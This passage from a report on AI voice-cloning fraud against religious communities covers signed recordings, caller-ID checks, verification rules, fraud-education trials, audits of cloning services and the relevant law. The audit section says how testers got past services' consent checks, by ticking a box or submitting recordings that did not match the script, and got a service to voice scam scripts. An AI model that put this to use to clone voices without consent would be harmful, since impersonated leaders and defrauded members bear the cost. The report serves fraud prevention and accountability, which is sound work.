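3. It bundles the list with the hash and signs the bundle with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
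4. It attaches the bundle, the signature and a certificate to the file. The certificate links the signer's name to a public key, which can check signatures made with the private key but cannot create them.
5. The recipient's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers.

In symbols, if a is the audio that arrives and H is the hash function, the file passes when

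H(a) = the hash in the bundle, and Verify(public key, bundle, signature) = true.

If someone changes the audio, the first condition fails. If they also change the hash to match, the second fails, because they do not have the private key to sign the new bundle. An honest editor whose software supports the standard can cut the file and add a second signed bundle that refers to the first, so recipients can follow the file's history.

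Signatures are far harder to forge than watermarks, but just as easy to lose. Many social media and messaging services compress uploads and discard attached information, including the signature, so the file looks like any other unsigned recording. A re-recording is a new file and has no signature either. As a partial remedy, C2PA allows a watermark in the audio to point to a copy of the credentials stored elsewhere, but this only works if the watermark survives.

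A missing signature is even weaker evidence than a missing watermark, since nearly all genuine recordings are unsigned. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that the audio has not changed since. It doesn't show that what the speaker says is true, or that the signer was honest about how the recording was made. An impostor who gets a certificate in their own name, or in a name that resembles the parish's, can sign a fake.

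### A parish that signs its sermons

A parish that wants to sign every sermon it puts online first has to decide who holds the private key. If the volunteer who edits the recordings keeps it on a laptop, anyone who steals it can produce forgeries that pass every check. If the company that hosts the sermons holds it, an intruder may only need the parish's password, much as someone took over Alan Beauchamp's Facebook account in the Ozarks. A diocese can probably protect a key better than either, and can cancel certificates when staff leave, but if it uses one key for all its parishes, a single theft affects them all. The certificate should name the parish or diocese, not the pastor, who may move on.

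Members with suitable software see a small symbol next to the sermon, which opens a panel with the signer's name, the date and the edits. Everyone else sees an ordinary video. A member who opens the panel has to know which name to expect. Even then the panel may help little, since Erscoi and Kinnunen found that a label naming a trusted source did not make listeners more accurate overall. The signature also covers only the recording, so if someone reposts a genuine appeal from the bishop next to their own payment link, the video will still pass the check.

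Messaging apps often remove the signature. When a member forwards the sermon to a family group, the app may compress it and drop the credentials, so the genuine clip arrives unsigned, as a forged one would. If the parish told members to reject everything unsigned, they would also reject many of its own messages. Members can compare a doubtful clip with the signed version on the parish website, if there is one, but a short voice message asking for money normally wouldn't have a signed version even if the pastor sent it.

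On a phone call there is no file to check, so the callers in Mérida-Badajoz could have used their copied voice even if the archdiocese had signed every recording it published. Signing does not prevent copying either, since a few seconds of speech from a signed sermon can be used to clone a voice just as well as a few seconds from an unsigned one.

Signing is most useful in a dispute over a public statement. If someone doctors a recording of a sermon to add an insult, the parish can produce the signed original to show what the pastor said. Signing would not have helped Eric Eiswert, the principal at Pikesville, because the forged recording was presented as a private conversation, and an archive of his signed speeches could not show that he never said something in his office.

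### What caller-ID authentication establishes

Callers can falsify the number that appears on the recipient's screen, so phone companies in the United States use a signing standard called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts attaches a signed statement about the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. In the strongest form, the first company confirms that it knows its customer and that the customer has the right to use the number. In a weaker form it confirms only that it knows the customer, and in the weakest only where the call entered its network. Older network equipment can lose the statement before it reaches the recipient's company.

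Even the strongest statement concerns only a phone number. It does not identify the speaker, so an impostor who calls from their own number can pass. The impostors in Campeche used other numbers under the bishop's name, so they had no need to falsify his. *A Real-Time AI-based Framework for Vishing Detection* (Jia, Nussbaum and Alt, 2026) also notes that caller-ID authentication struggles against falsified numbers and cannot assess what a caller says. Caller-ID authentication does not cover WhatsApp calls like those to the Russian Orthodox priests, because they bypass the phone network's calling system.

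Google's newer check goes further by verifying the call with the contact's own phone. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) explains that when a contact calls, their phone silently sends an encrypted confirmation. If a call shows the contact's number but no confirmation arrives, the recipient's phone checks with the contact's phone whether it is making a call. If it isn't, a warning advises the recipient to hang up. This would work against a caller who combines a cloned voice with the pastor's falsified number, however good the clone is, because the check doesn't rely on the voice.

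The pastor and the member both need Google's phone app on a fairly recent Android phone, and the member must have the pastor's number saved as a contact. If the pastor uses an iPhone, the check does not work. It also does not cover calls from unfamiliar numbers, such as one from an impostor who claims that the pastor's phone is broken, and a call from the pastor's stolen phone would pass. Lynch and colleagues, who work on the product at Google, give no error rates. Members might also take the lack of a warning to mean that a call is safe, when it may only mean that one of the two phones does not support the check.

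### Authorised copies and dishonest originals

Justin Lester's AI double shows why even a perfect detector of synthetic speech could not tell fraud from legitimate use. Lester, a pastor in Vallejo, connected the double to his YouTube, TikTok and Instagram accounts, his books and every sermon he has preached, according to Crumpler in *What can we learn from the US pastor*. Ginter (2026), in *California Pastor Takes Ministry into the AI Age*, reports that Lester built it on Delphi.ai, and that it covers only certain topics and tells people to call him when a matter is too serious. According to Manzhos in *Is AI harming or helping faith communities?*, someone who phones Lester in the middle of the night may also hear an AI responder in his voice.

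A detector could correctly flag the voice on those night-time calls as synthetic, but a member who took the warning as a sign of fraud would be mistaken. To use invented numbers, if the responder handles 49 calls for every forged call in Lester's voice, a perfect detector would flag all 50, and only one of those alarms would concern a fraud.

A watermark that carried an account number could help here, because software could then distinguish Lester's own double from a copy made elsewhere. His members would need access to that software, and the mark would have to remain readable over the phone. The responder also complicates call-back checks, because a member who phones Lester's real number at night about a strange request may reach the AI instead of the pastor. The AI's answer should not count as his confirmation.

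The opposite error is to trust a recording because the voice is real. The SEC alleges that Cynthia Petion made false statements in a voice memo to NovaTech investors. The memo was apparently genuine, so an accurate detector would have passed it, and if she had signed it, the signature would have been valid. A recording of a pastor sincerely recommending a Ponzi scheme would pass the same checks. Many impersonations also involve no recording. The email to the woman in Grimes County gave a detector no voice to analyse, and a signed archive of her pastor's sermons would not have warned her about it.

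## What communities can do

Communities can check the request itself, in addition to using detectors and signatures to check a recording or call. If members know how their leader asks for money and where the money should go, they can refuse a false appeal without deciding whether the voice is real. The same check applies to emails, human impersonators and flawless voice clones.

### Rules for asking and paying

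Communities can publish a rule about how they ask for money. The Archdiocese of Mérida-Badajoz, for example, never asks for donations by phone, so a parishioner who knows this can hang up on a caller who does, however convincing the voice. Such a rule helps most if people hear it before the first fraudulent call. Bryce Allison, chief technology officer of the American Bible Society, gave similar advice in August 2026, according to Giatti's *AI has an 'impersonation problem', American Bible Society warns*. He urged pastors to tell their congregations about AI-generated videos that ask for donations in their names, and said every ministry should work out beforehand how its people would know that a message really came from it.

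A rule that leaders never ask for money by phone fails if the leader breaks it. Suppose a congregation gets one forged phone appeal a year. If the pastor never phones for money, members can treat any such call as forged. But if the pastor also makes nine genuine appeals, because the heating has failed or a family needs help, only one in ten is forged, and members learn to trust the calls. The rule also has to cover every channel, since a ban on phone requests doesn't stop false profiles like those in Campeche.

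Fixed giving channels protect members at the point of payment, because members give only through the collection plate, the account printed in the bulletin or the community's own website. An impostor may then convince a member and still receive nothing. Someone could still take over the channel itself. Whoever broke into Alan Beauchamp's Facebook account could have posted a payment link where his congregation expected genuine news. A community should therefore announce a new giving account in at least two places, such as the printed bulletin and the Sunday service, before anyone uses it.

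Calling the leader to confirm also interrupts the request, as long as the member doesn't use a number from the message or reply in the same chat. Contacting the real pastor helped prevent any loss in Catawba County and stopped a second payment in Hanover. The check fails if a thief has the leader's phone, if an AI responder answers it, or if the victim believes the impostor over the real leader, as Jennifer LeClaire's follower did. It can also fail if the leader doesn't pick up and the member pays anyway.

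A shared code word tests the caller during the request itself. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and partially sighted people, mentions a family that adopted code words after fake emergency calls to older people they knew. The participant said the voices were AI-generated. Code words suit a family or a few officers much better than a congregation. If each person who knows the word has a 1% chance of letting it slip (an invented figure), the chance that it stays secret is

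0.99³ ≈ 97% among three people, and 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2% among 400.

People also forget code words they never use. The officers can't tell a real pastor who has forgotten the code word from an impostor, so they need a call-back check as a backup.

Two-person approval and a waiting period both delay the payment. With two-person approval, the impostor has to deceive a second officer, who was not on the phone and feels less pressure. This doesn't help if the second officer approves whatever the first one sends, or if one person holds both passwords. A waiting period keeps the impostor from rushing the officers and gives the real leader time to call back. It fails if the officers make exceptions for emergencies, since nearly every false request is presented as an emergency, or if nobody uses the time to check the request.

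### A treasurer and an urgent voice message

Suppose a church treasurer receives a voice message that sounds like the pastor. The speaker says the roofing contractor has changed banks and the crew will leave unless $9,500 reaches the new account that day. He adds that he is visiting someone in hospital and cannot talk. The church requires a call-back, a second officer's approval and a wait of one working day before any payment to a new account.

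The treasurer phones the pastor on the number in her own address book without first trying to judge whether the message sounds like him. In Tang and Groh's experiment, listeners' impressions barely helped them tell whether a message was fake, and she has to make the same calls whatever her impression. The pastor doesn't answer. The message had given her a reason to expect that, so she learns almost nothing from his silence, and she does not pay.

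She then phones the contractor, using the number on an old invoice, and asks whether the firm has changed banks. This call matters as much as the first because only the contractor can confirm the account. The pastor may really have sent the message after an impostor fooled him with an email in the contractor's name. He would then confirm the request in good faith, and the money would still go to a thief.

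The contractor's office says its account is unchanged. At six o'clock, a call comes in from the pastor's number. Callers can fake a number, so the treasurer offers to call back, then does so and learns that the pastor has sent nothing.

If a thief had stolen the pastor's phone and answered the call-back in a cloned voice, the treasurer would have received a false confirmation. The call to the contractor would still have exposed the fraud. The second officer might also have caught it if he had asked whom the treasurer had phoned and on which numbers.

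Her bank might have been a last safeguard. OECD's *Protecting Consumers from Financial Scams and Frauds* describes a European Union rule on euro transfers, under which the payer gets an alert if the payee's name does not match the name on the account. That would catch an impostor who gave the contractor's name with somebody else's account number, but not one who told the treasurer to expect an unfamiliar name. Stronger login security would not have helped, because the real account holder was making the payment. In Italy, 90% of fraud cases involved payments that users had authorised themselves through such checks.

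If the message had been genuine, the procedure would have cost a few phone calls and a day's delay. If one such message in 20 is forged (again an invented figure), paying at once carries an expected loss of

$9,500 / 20 = $475.

Skipping the checks would make sense only if delaying the roof by a day cost more than that. That evening the treasurer saves the voice message, which may be the only evidence of how the impostor made it. She reports the attempt to the police, and the pastor warns the members.

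### Evidence on delays and trusted contacts

The advice on call-back checks and code words rests on reasoning and a few incidents like those in Catawba County and Hanover. No trial seems to have compared communities that use these measures with communities that don't. The same is true of published rules, fixed giving channels and two-person approval.

There is better evidence for delays, although it comes from investment accounts. In 2016, US states began to pass laws that allowed, but did not require, financial professionals to act when they suspected that someone was exploiting an older client. They could speak to a trusted contact, and they could hold a payment for 15 to 25 days, with a possible extension of ten more. Thirty states had adopted such laws by the end of 2020. Because they did so at different times, *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and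 Yi, 2022) compares changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one.

Monthly reports of elder financial abuse fell by 3% of a standard deviation in the first year and 7% in the second. A standard deviation measures how much the monthly county figures normally vary, so these effects are small. Financial crimes against older people in police data also fell, especially the more costly ones, which suggests that abuse itself declined and that reports did not fall only because advisers had cleared up more suspicions by phone.

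The study cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of the trusted contact. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that nine in ten cases were handled by reaching out to the contact, and that the hold was a last resort. This resembles a call-back check by a bank, so it gives call-backs some indirect support. But the laws mostly covered brokers and investment advisers, who never see a gift card purchase. The rules for banks on holding payments also vary by state. In a report on those rules, the American Bankers Association Foundation stressed that banks need legal protection to stop a customer's payment.

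### Evidence on education and warnings

Researchers have tested fraud education more thoroughly than payment rules. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) gave 1,976 US adults either a three-minute video lesson, the same lesson as text, or no lesson, and asked how likely they would be to invest in fraudulent and genuine offers. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) ran a trial with 3,000 people in India. Some played a 15-minute game that simulated scams, including false appeals to authority, while others watched ordinary awareness videos or played an unrelated game.

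Two studies measured actual fraud. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) studied older Americans who had already paid a mail fraudster. Some received a letter from the postal inspection service, some received the letter and five more mailings, and a control group received nothing. The researchers then checked whose payments turned up in mail the service had intercepted. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) studied a warning that a Danish bank sent through its online portal to customers over 40. The researchers compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers.

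| Study | What people received | Outcome | Result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues | One short lesson | Stated interest in fraudulent investments | About 40% lower | No effect left at six months |
| Burke and colleagues | A lesson and a reminder after three months | Same | 9.5% lower at six months | At least three months after the reminder |
| Roy and colleagues | A 15-minute game | Recognising scams in a test | Moderate improvement | Still visible after 21 days |
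| DeLiema and colleagues | One letter | Paying another mail fraudster | 8.6% lower | Measured over four months |
| DeLiema and colleagues | One letter and five mailings | Same | 22.4% lower | Measured over four months |
| Jensen and colleagues | One mass message | Becoming a fraud victim | No detectable effect | Measured for up to six months |

The Danish result is discouraging because the warning told customers to hang up on callers who asked for personal details, and most of the fraud was committed by phone (149 of 247 cases). Customers may not have opened the message, or may not have remembered it when a fraudster called months later. An expert at the bank also pointed out that it is odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers from the bank. A pastor who uses a voice message to warn people about voice messages has the same problem, and would do better to give the warning in person.

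Repetition seems to matter more than the form of the lesson. Burke's text and video worked about equally well at first, but after six months only people who had received a reminder showed any benefit. In the postal trial, repeated mailings produced more than twice the reduction that a single letter did. The extra mailings went out two weeks apart over much of the four-month measurement period, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasted afterwards.

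Warning people by phone also looks promising. Jensen and colleagues describe two American experiments in which volunteers called people at risk. In the first, from 2003, volunteers reached 119 people whose names were on fraudsters' call lists. Those who heard a warning were significantly less receptive to a mock fraudulent sales call within the next five days. The second involved 895 past victims, who received a mock scam call two or four weeks after the warning. Over that time, a warning about the same scam lost some of its effect, while a warning about a different scam remained effective. This suggests that a congregation should teach members the general pattern of an urgent, secret request for money as well as describing the latest fake.

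A congregation already has weekly meetings and volunteers who know the members, so it can easily repeat the advice. But written advice is not enough for everyone. In Burke's trial, the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests gained almost nothing from the lesson and reminder. Six months later, those in this group who had only read the text were less worried about losing money than similar people who had received no lesson. None of these trials used a warning from a leader the participants knew, or tested participants with a copy of that leader's voice.

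### Does checking weaken trust?

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that people should treat anything they see or hear as potentially fake until they have verified it.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* recommends an approach from computer networks, where systems treat every login as hostile until they have checked it. But congregations and village associations depend on members trusting each other enough to lend money and look after each other's children without asking for proof. Phoning an elder back to check a request may suggest that his word is not good enough. If everyone did this all the time, the loss of trust would harm the community even where impostors stole nothing.

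A common argument for verification rules is that checking everyone's requests does not imply suspicion of anyone. Two people can count the Sunday collection together without either being suspected of theft, and a treasurer can phone back about every new account without implying that she distrusts the pastor. This works best if the leader proposes the rule and thanks the people who follow it, because a treasurer who hears irritation in the pastor's voice learns to skip the next call. The rule needs to cover only money, passwords and personal data, not birthday greetings or requests to visit the sick. Two-person approval also restrains a dishonest leader, which testing whether a voice is real does not.

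The trials give the reply some support. Immediately after Burke's lesson, interest in a genuine investment also fell, by about 12% with the text and 7% with the video. Six months later that side effect had gone, and people who had received the reminder were still warier only of the fraudulent offers. Roy and colleagues also found that players became more suspicious of genuine offers, such as discounts, but this had faded after 21 days. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) found in a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria that timely anti-fraud lessons increased trust in digital financial services, possibly because people who can recognise a fraud feel safer using the real service.

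All of this concerns trust in companies and offers, and a member's trust in her pastor may work differently. The reply is also weaker in communities where questioning an elder is itself disrespectful, or where the elder collects money by word of mouth, with no treasurer or printed bulletin. One suggestion, based on reasoning alone, is that the elder could name a relative or an officer to answer members' questions, so that nobody has to challenge him directly.

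### Reporting and support

*SCAM ALERT* (2023), from the Georgia Attorney General's Office, advises victims who have already paid to contact the bank, money transfer company or gift card provider immediately, and then to report the fraud to the police, the state and the FTC. The alert is addressed to faith communities in general and mentions messages that impersonate rabbis, priests, pastors and imams. An earlier *SCAM ALERT* (2020) from the same office also advises people to forward the false email to the organisation whose leader it imitates, so that the organisation can warn its members.

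Close to 90% of fraud cases go unreported, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, and close communities also tend to settle matters among themselves. A community can make reporting less embarrassing by asking for every suspicious message, including the ones that fooled nobody, so that a victim's report is one of many. Public warnings can describe the message without naming the victim. Letting people report to someone other than the leader may also help, since victims may be most ashamed in front of the person they thought they were helping.

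There is little research on which kinds of emotional support work. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes the study of therapeutic programmes for fraud victims as only just emerging. The evidence for practical follow-up is stronger, because everyone in the postal trial had paid a fraudster before, and repeated contact made them less likely to pay again. A church visitor who calls on a victim every couple of weeks and mentions that other fraudsters may target them would be doing something similar.

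Isolated members need this contact before they lose anything. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* identifies loneliness and financial insecurity as conditions that make people more receptive to fraudulent promises. DeLiema and Sur (2022), in *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility*, used seven years of data on older adults to simulate the effects of different kinds of help. Improving well-being reduced susceptibility more than improving financial and health literacy did, and even a 10% gain in well-being made a significant difference. The simulation does not show that visits or shared meals would produce such a gain. Carlin and colleagues found that the laws on holds and trusted contacts had more effect where older people were socially isolated, which they measured partly by the number of religious congregations per head. A member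 who lives alone could therefore benefit from giving their bank the name of a trusted contact.

Members who speak another language need to hear the rules in that language from someone who can answer their questions. Georgia publishes its consumer guide for older adults in English, Spanish and Korean. In India, the Consumer Education and Research Centre runs the Aware Consumer Village initiative, which offers village volunteers, legal support and free helplines, according to Consumers International's *New Scams Barometer*. A migrants' association could organize volunteers and a helpline on a small scale, with one number that members can call in their own language before they send money.

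Blind members may rely more than anyone else on voice to recognise a caller. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* pointed out that visual identity checks are inaccessible to blind people, which leaves them with voice checks, perhaps the kind most vulnerable to AI. Blind members can use call-backs and code words, but they can't see an account number in a printed bulletin, so someone has to read it to them or record it on a phone line they already know.

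## What developers and platforms owe

Even a community that guards its own payments cannot stop a stranger from copying its leader's voice. The company that makes the copy could require the leader's consent first, but most of the companies that testers have examined since 2024 asked for little more than the customer's assurance of that consent.

### What cloning services ask for

In March 2025, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a detailed comparison, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. NBC Miami reported how the two stricter services differed.

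| Service | Proof of consent it asked for | How well the check worked | Needed to open an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | No obstacle | More than a name and email address |
| Speechify | A ticked box | No obstacle | Name, email address or both |
| PlayHT | A ticked box | No obstacle | Name, email address or both |
| Lovo | A ticked box | No obstacle | Name, email address or both |
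| Resemble AI | Speech recorded on the spot | Researchers easily got around it | More than a name and email address |
| Descript | A recorded statement of consent | Somewhat effective | Name, email address or both |

Earlier audits found similar gaps. In 2024 the news outlet Proof examined eight services and concluded that most made "little or no attempt" to confirm consent, according to letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested six tools with politicians' voices and got convincing clones in 80% of cases.

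The most recent audit, Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), covers only Speechify and asks regulators to act against the company. Law students at UCLA prepared it. By then Speechify was asking customers to read a script aloud, but the testers say it accepted recordings that did not match the script. They cloned the voices of a private person and Joe Biden. The service also read out several scam scripts, including one in which a boss or school principal claims to be stuck in a confidential meeting and asks for Apple gift cards. That script resembles the emails that reached churches in Hanover and Grimes County.

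These are allegations from an advocacy group that wants enforcement, and no regulator has ruled on them. But the complaint shows why an audit has to test a safeguard as well as note that it exists, since a customer can't tell a script that nobody checks from one that works.

Nobody outside the voice cloning companies knows how often their safeguards stop misuse. In April 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED about this. She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for fraud, how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it had caught only after the clone was made. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), ElevenLabs replied publicly that it has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", and the other three did not immediately respond. The ElevenLabs statement that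 Axios quotes includes none of the figures Hassan requested.

### What each safeguard can do

A good consent check for voice cloning has two parts. First, the service shows the customer a new sentence to read aloud, and speech-recognition software confirms the words. This guards against the use of old recordings, since a sermon archive is unlikely to contain the sentence. Second, speaker-recognition software compares the customer's voice with the voice in the sample, using a measure such as cosine similarity, and the service makes the clone only if the two are close enough. This ties the consent to the voice being copied.

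NBC Miami notes that someone could fake the consent statement with a clone from another service, so one careless company weakens its competitors' checks. Clones can also fool speaker-recognition software, as the Argentine forensic test showed.

A company may not apply its best check to every product. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says the company requires "technological verification" for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. The Consumer Reports researchers only had to tick a box to clone a voice, so they evidently used an easier route.

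Identity checks, tracing and bans work mostly after the harm is done. ElevenLabs says it can trace generated audio back to the originating accounts. If the customer paid by card, police can then look for that person, as in Pikesville, where evidence of a paid subscription to a cloning website helped identify the forger. But tracing requires a recording, and it fails if the criminal used a stolen card. A ban hardly hinders a fraudster on a service where anyone can open another account with a new email address.

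Consumer Reports also wants services to block phrases common in scams. This could catch a fake tax demand or plea for bail money. It would be less effective against a forged appeal from a pastor, because real pastors also ask for money, for example for building repairs.

### Why blocked-voice lists miss local leaders

Some services keep a list of voices that nobody may clone. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* says its list covers "prominent public figures", and Biometric Update's *Hi mom its me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection* puts the number of figures in the hundreds. The United States has about 350,000 religious congregations, so nearly all of their leaders must be missing from the list. A village imam or a head teacher is almost certainly not on such a list, though the archbishop of a large city might be.

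Adding them all would cause a different problem. The service has to compare each new sample with every voice on the list, and each comparison carries a small risk of a false match. If that risk is f and the list has N voices, the chance that an innocent customer matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

Suppose the comparisons are independent and the software makes a false match once in every 10,000, an invented figure. With 500 voices on the list, it would block about 4.9% of innocent customers by mistake. With 350,000 voices, it would block practically all of them. To keep the error at 4.9% with the longer list, the software would have to make false matches 700 times less often, about once in seven million comparisons. The company would also have to collect voice samples from hundreds of thousands of people who have no other dealings with it.

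A spoken consent check avoids this because it compares only two recordings. It protects a little-known imam just as well as a president, so it is a much better safeguard for community leaders.

### Consent by default at Meta

Meta briefly tried the opposite rule for images. On 7 July 2026 it launched an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let people create pictures of any adult with a public Instagram account. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026) explains that the feature was on by default and sent no notification, so anyone who objected had to find the setting and opt out. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports criticism from privacy advocates and representatives of celebrities.

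Meta removed the feature on 10 July and said it had "missed the mark", according to Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*. No one is reported to have used it to impersonate a community leader. But a priest might keep a public account so that parishioners can find him, and anyone who knew his username could have used the feature on him. Celebrities with agents were best placed to object in those three days, and other account holders benefited from their complaints.

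### Models that anyone can download

Meta could withdraw its feature so quickly because the software ran on Meta's own computers. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up that control. Users need no account and leave no log with the developer, and anyone who can edit the surrounding code can skip a consent check or watermarking step. After finding that people had used VibeVoice, an open speech model, in ways the company did not intend, Microsoft disabled its public code repository in September 2025, but copies stayed available elsewhere.

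Before release, developers can build the watermark into the model itself, which makes it harder to remove than one added in a separate step at the end. They can also withhold the speaker encoder, so that users can choose only from voices the developer supplies. A skilled user can undo either measure by retraining the model or training a replacement encoder. The measures would still stop some people, and a forger like the one in Pikesville, who bought a subscription, may be more typical of local cases than a skilled programmer.

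### Who paid for the Biden robocall

The best-known voice-cloning case shows how the law has divided responsibility. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of residents received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them to save their vote for the November election. The political consultant Steve Kramer commissioned the call, and Brookman says that Kramer and a magician made the audio with ElevenLabs. According to the League of Women Voters, which sued over the calls, Kramer took 36 hours to create and send them.

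| Participant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Commissioned the calls | Acquitted of all state criminal charges; $6 million federal penalty; lost the voters' civil suit by default |
| The magician | Made the audio | Not a defendant in the civil suit |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried the calls | Paid $1 million to settle with the regulator; settled the civil suit |
| Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting | Helped to distribute the calls | Settled the civil suit |
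| ElevenLabs | Supplied the cloning tool | Banned the account; not a defendant in the civil suit |

Early reports of the case don't reflect how it ended. Fortune (2024) reported more than two dozen criminal charges against Kramer and a proposed $2 million fine for Lingo. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024. A jury acquitted Kramer of every charge in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), although he had admitted creating the calls. He had argued that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate in that primary.

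The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposes the $6 million penalty under the Truth in Caller ID Act because the calls displayed somebody else's number, not because they used a cloned voice. Lingo's fault also concerned the number, because it had attached the strongest form of caller-ID statement to the calls. An impostor who called from their own phone in a pastor's voice would break neither rule.

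The civil suit covered the AI-generated voice itself. The League of Women Voters says the court found that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, two state election laws and the main US law on telephone marketing. The court awarded damages to three voters and banned him from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. The League's *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* reports that Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting had accepted a consent judgment in May 2025. Three of the four claims applied because the calls concerned an election, so most of the ruling would not help a parish whose leader was impersonated.

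ElevenLabs seems to have lost only a customer over the Biden audio deepfake. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that the company's detection tool rated a cleaned-up version of the recording an 84% match with its technology. The case shows that tracing can work when a recording exists and the search for its maker draws national attention.

### US law in December 2026

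The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids people to pose as a government body, a business or an officer of either. It counts not-for-profit organisations as businesses, so it probably covers someone who poses as a parish's pastor or a public school's principal to get money. It does not clearly cover someone who poses as a village elder or a respected retired teacher, who holds no office in any organisation.

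The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) made two proposals that would have widened the rule. The first would have banned the impersonation of individuals. The second would have made suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that impostors would use their products. The FTC gave an AI platform that creates images, video or text as an example of a supplier. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned that it was hard to predict how the FTC would judge what a company had "reason to know".

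Trade groups asked whether the supplier proposal would force companies to police misuse and discourage useful products, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's claim that complying would cost nothing. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the proposal "at this time", according to the Federal Register (2024). The proposal on individuals had wider support, including from Andreessen Horowitz, and went to a hearing in January 2025. It would have changed the rule's title, but the FTC (2026) was still using the old title in September 2026, so the proposal does not appear to have become law.

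In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to act against platforms whose ad-optimization practices may be promoting impersonation scams. Ad-optimization systems learn who responds to an ad and show it to similar people. If a few devout pensioners click on an ad in which a fake archbishop sells oil shares, the system may show the ad to more devout pensioners. The notice contains no specific rule, and the FTC may take no action.

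Only the FTC can enforce its rule, so neither a leader nor a victim can sue under it. In October 2026 the agency said it had won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect, according to Newsroom America. That is about 2% of what people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone.

Victims can sue over some calls that use AI voices, but they first have to find the caller. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A caller who uses one generally needs the recipient's prior consent, and the recipient can claim $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a person who speaks through voice conversion software. The Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of this law.

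State laws give leaders more protection. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects everyone's voice and also covers companies that distribute a tool whose primary purpose is to copy people without permission. A company like Speechify could argue that its tool's primary purpose is to read text aloud. Pennsylvania and Washington have made some digital forgeries a crime. Older rules help celebrities most. In a 1988 case over an imitation of the singer Bette Midler, a federal appeals court protected a voice that was distinctive and "widely known", a standard few head teachers could meet.

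People have begun to use these laws against voice-cloning companies. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under the state's privacy and consumer laws against Lovo, which they accuse of selling clones of their voices.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness. One of its sponsors told a 2024 Senate hearing that it would make companies liable for producing unauthorised copies and platforms liable for hosting them (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). The current version would let platforms avoid liability by removing copies after a complaint. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, sponsors would have to introduce it again.

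Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. The Consumer Federation of America argues that a voice-cloning company cannot use this defence, because it generates the speech instead of hosting it. The argument is reasonable, since the company's software makes the voice even though the customer supplies the words, but courts have not yet settled whether the defence applies.

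### Rules in Europe and Australia

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI generators to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images and video. People who publish deepfakes in a professional capacity must disclose them. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to give providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The duty also covers open-source systems, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

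Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require companies to get a person's consent before cloning their voice. A company that correctly marks its output as AI-generated can still clone a bishop's voice for a stranger without violating the article, although data protection law may forbid it. A nun who hears the clone over the phone also has no way to read the mark.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it online. It must also prioritise reports from organisations that national regulators have approved as "trusted flaggers". A bishops' conference or a federation of mosques could apply for that status, which might help with accounts that impersonate clergy.

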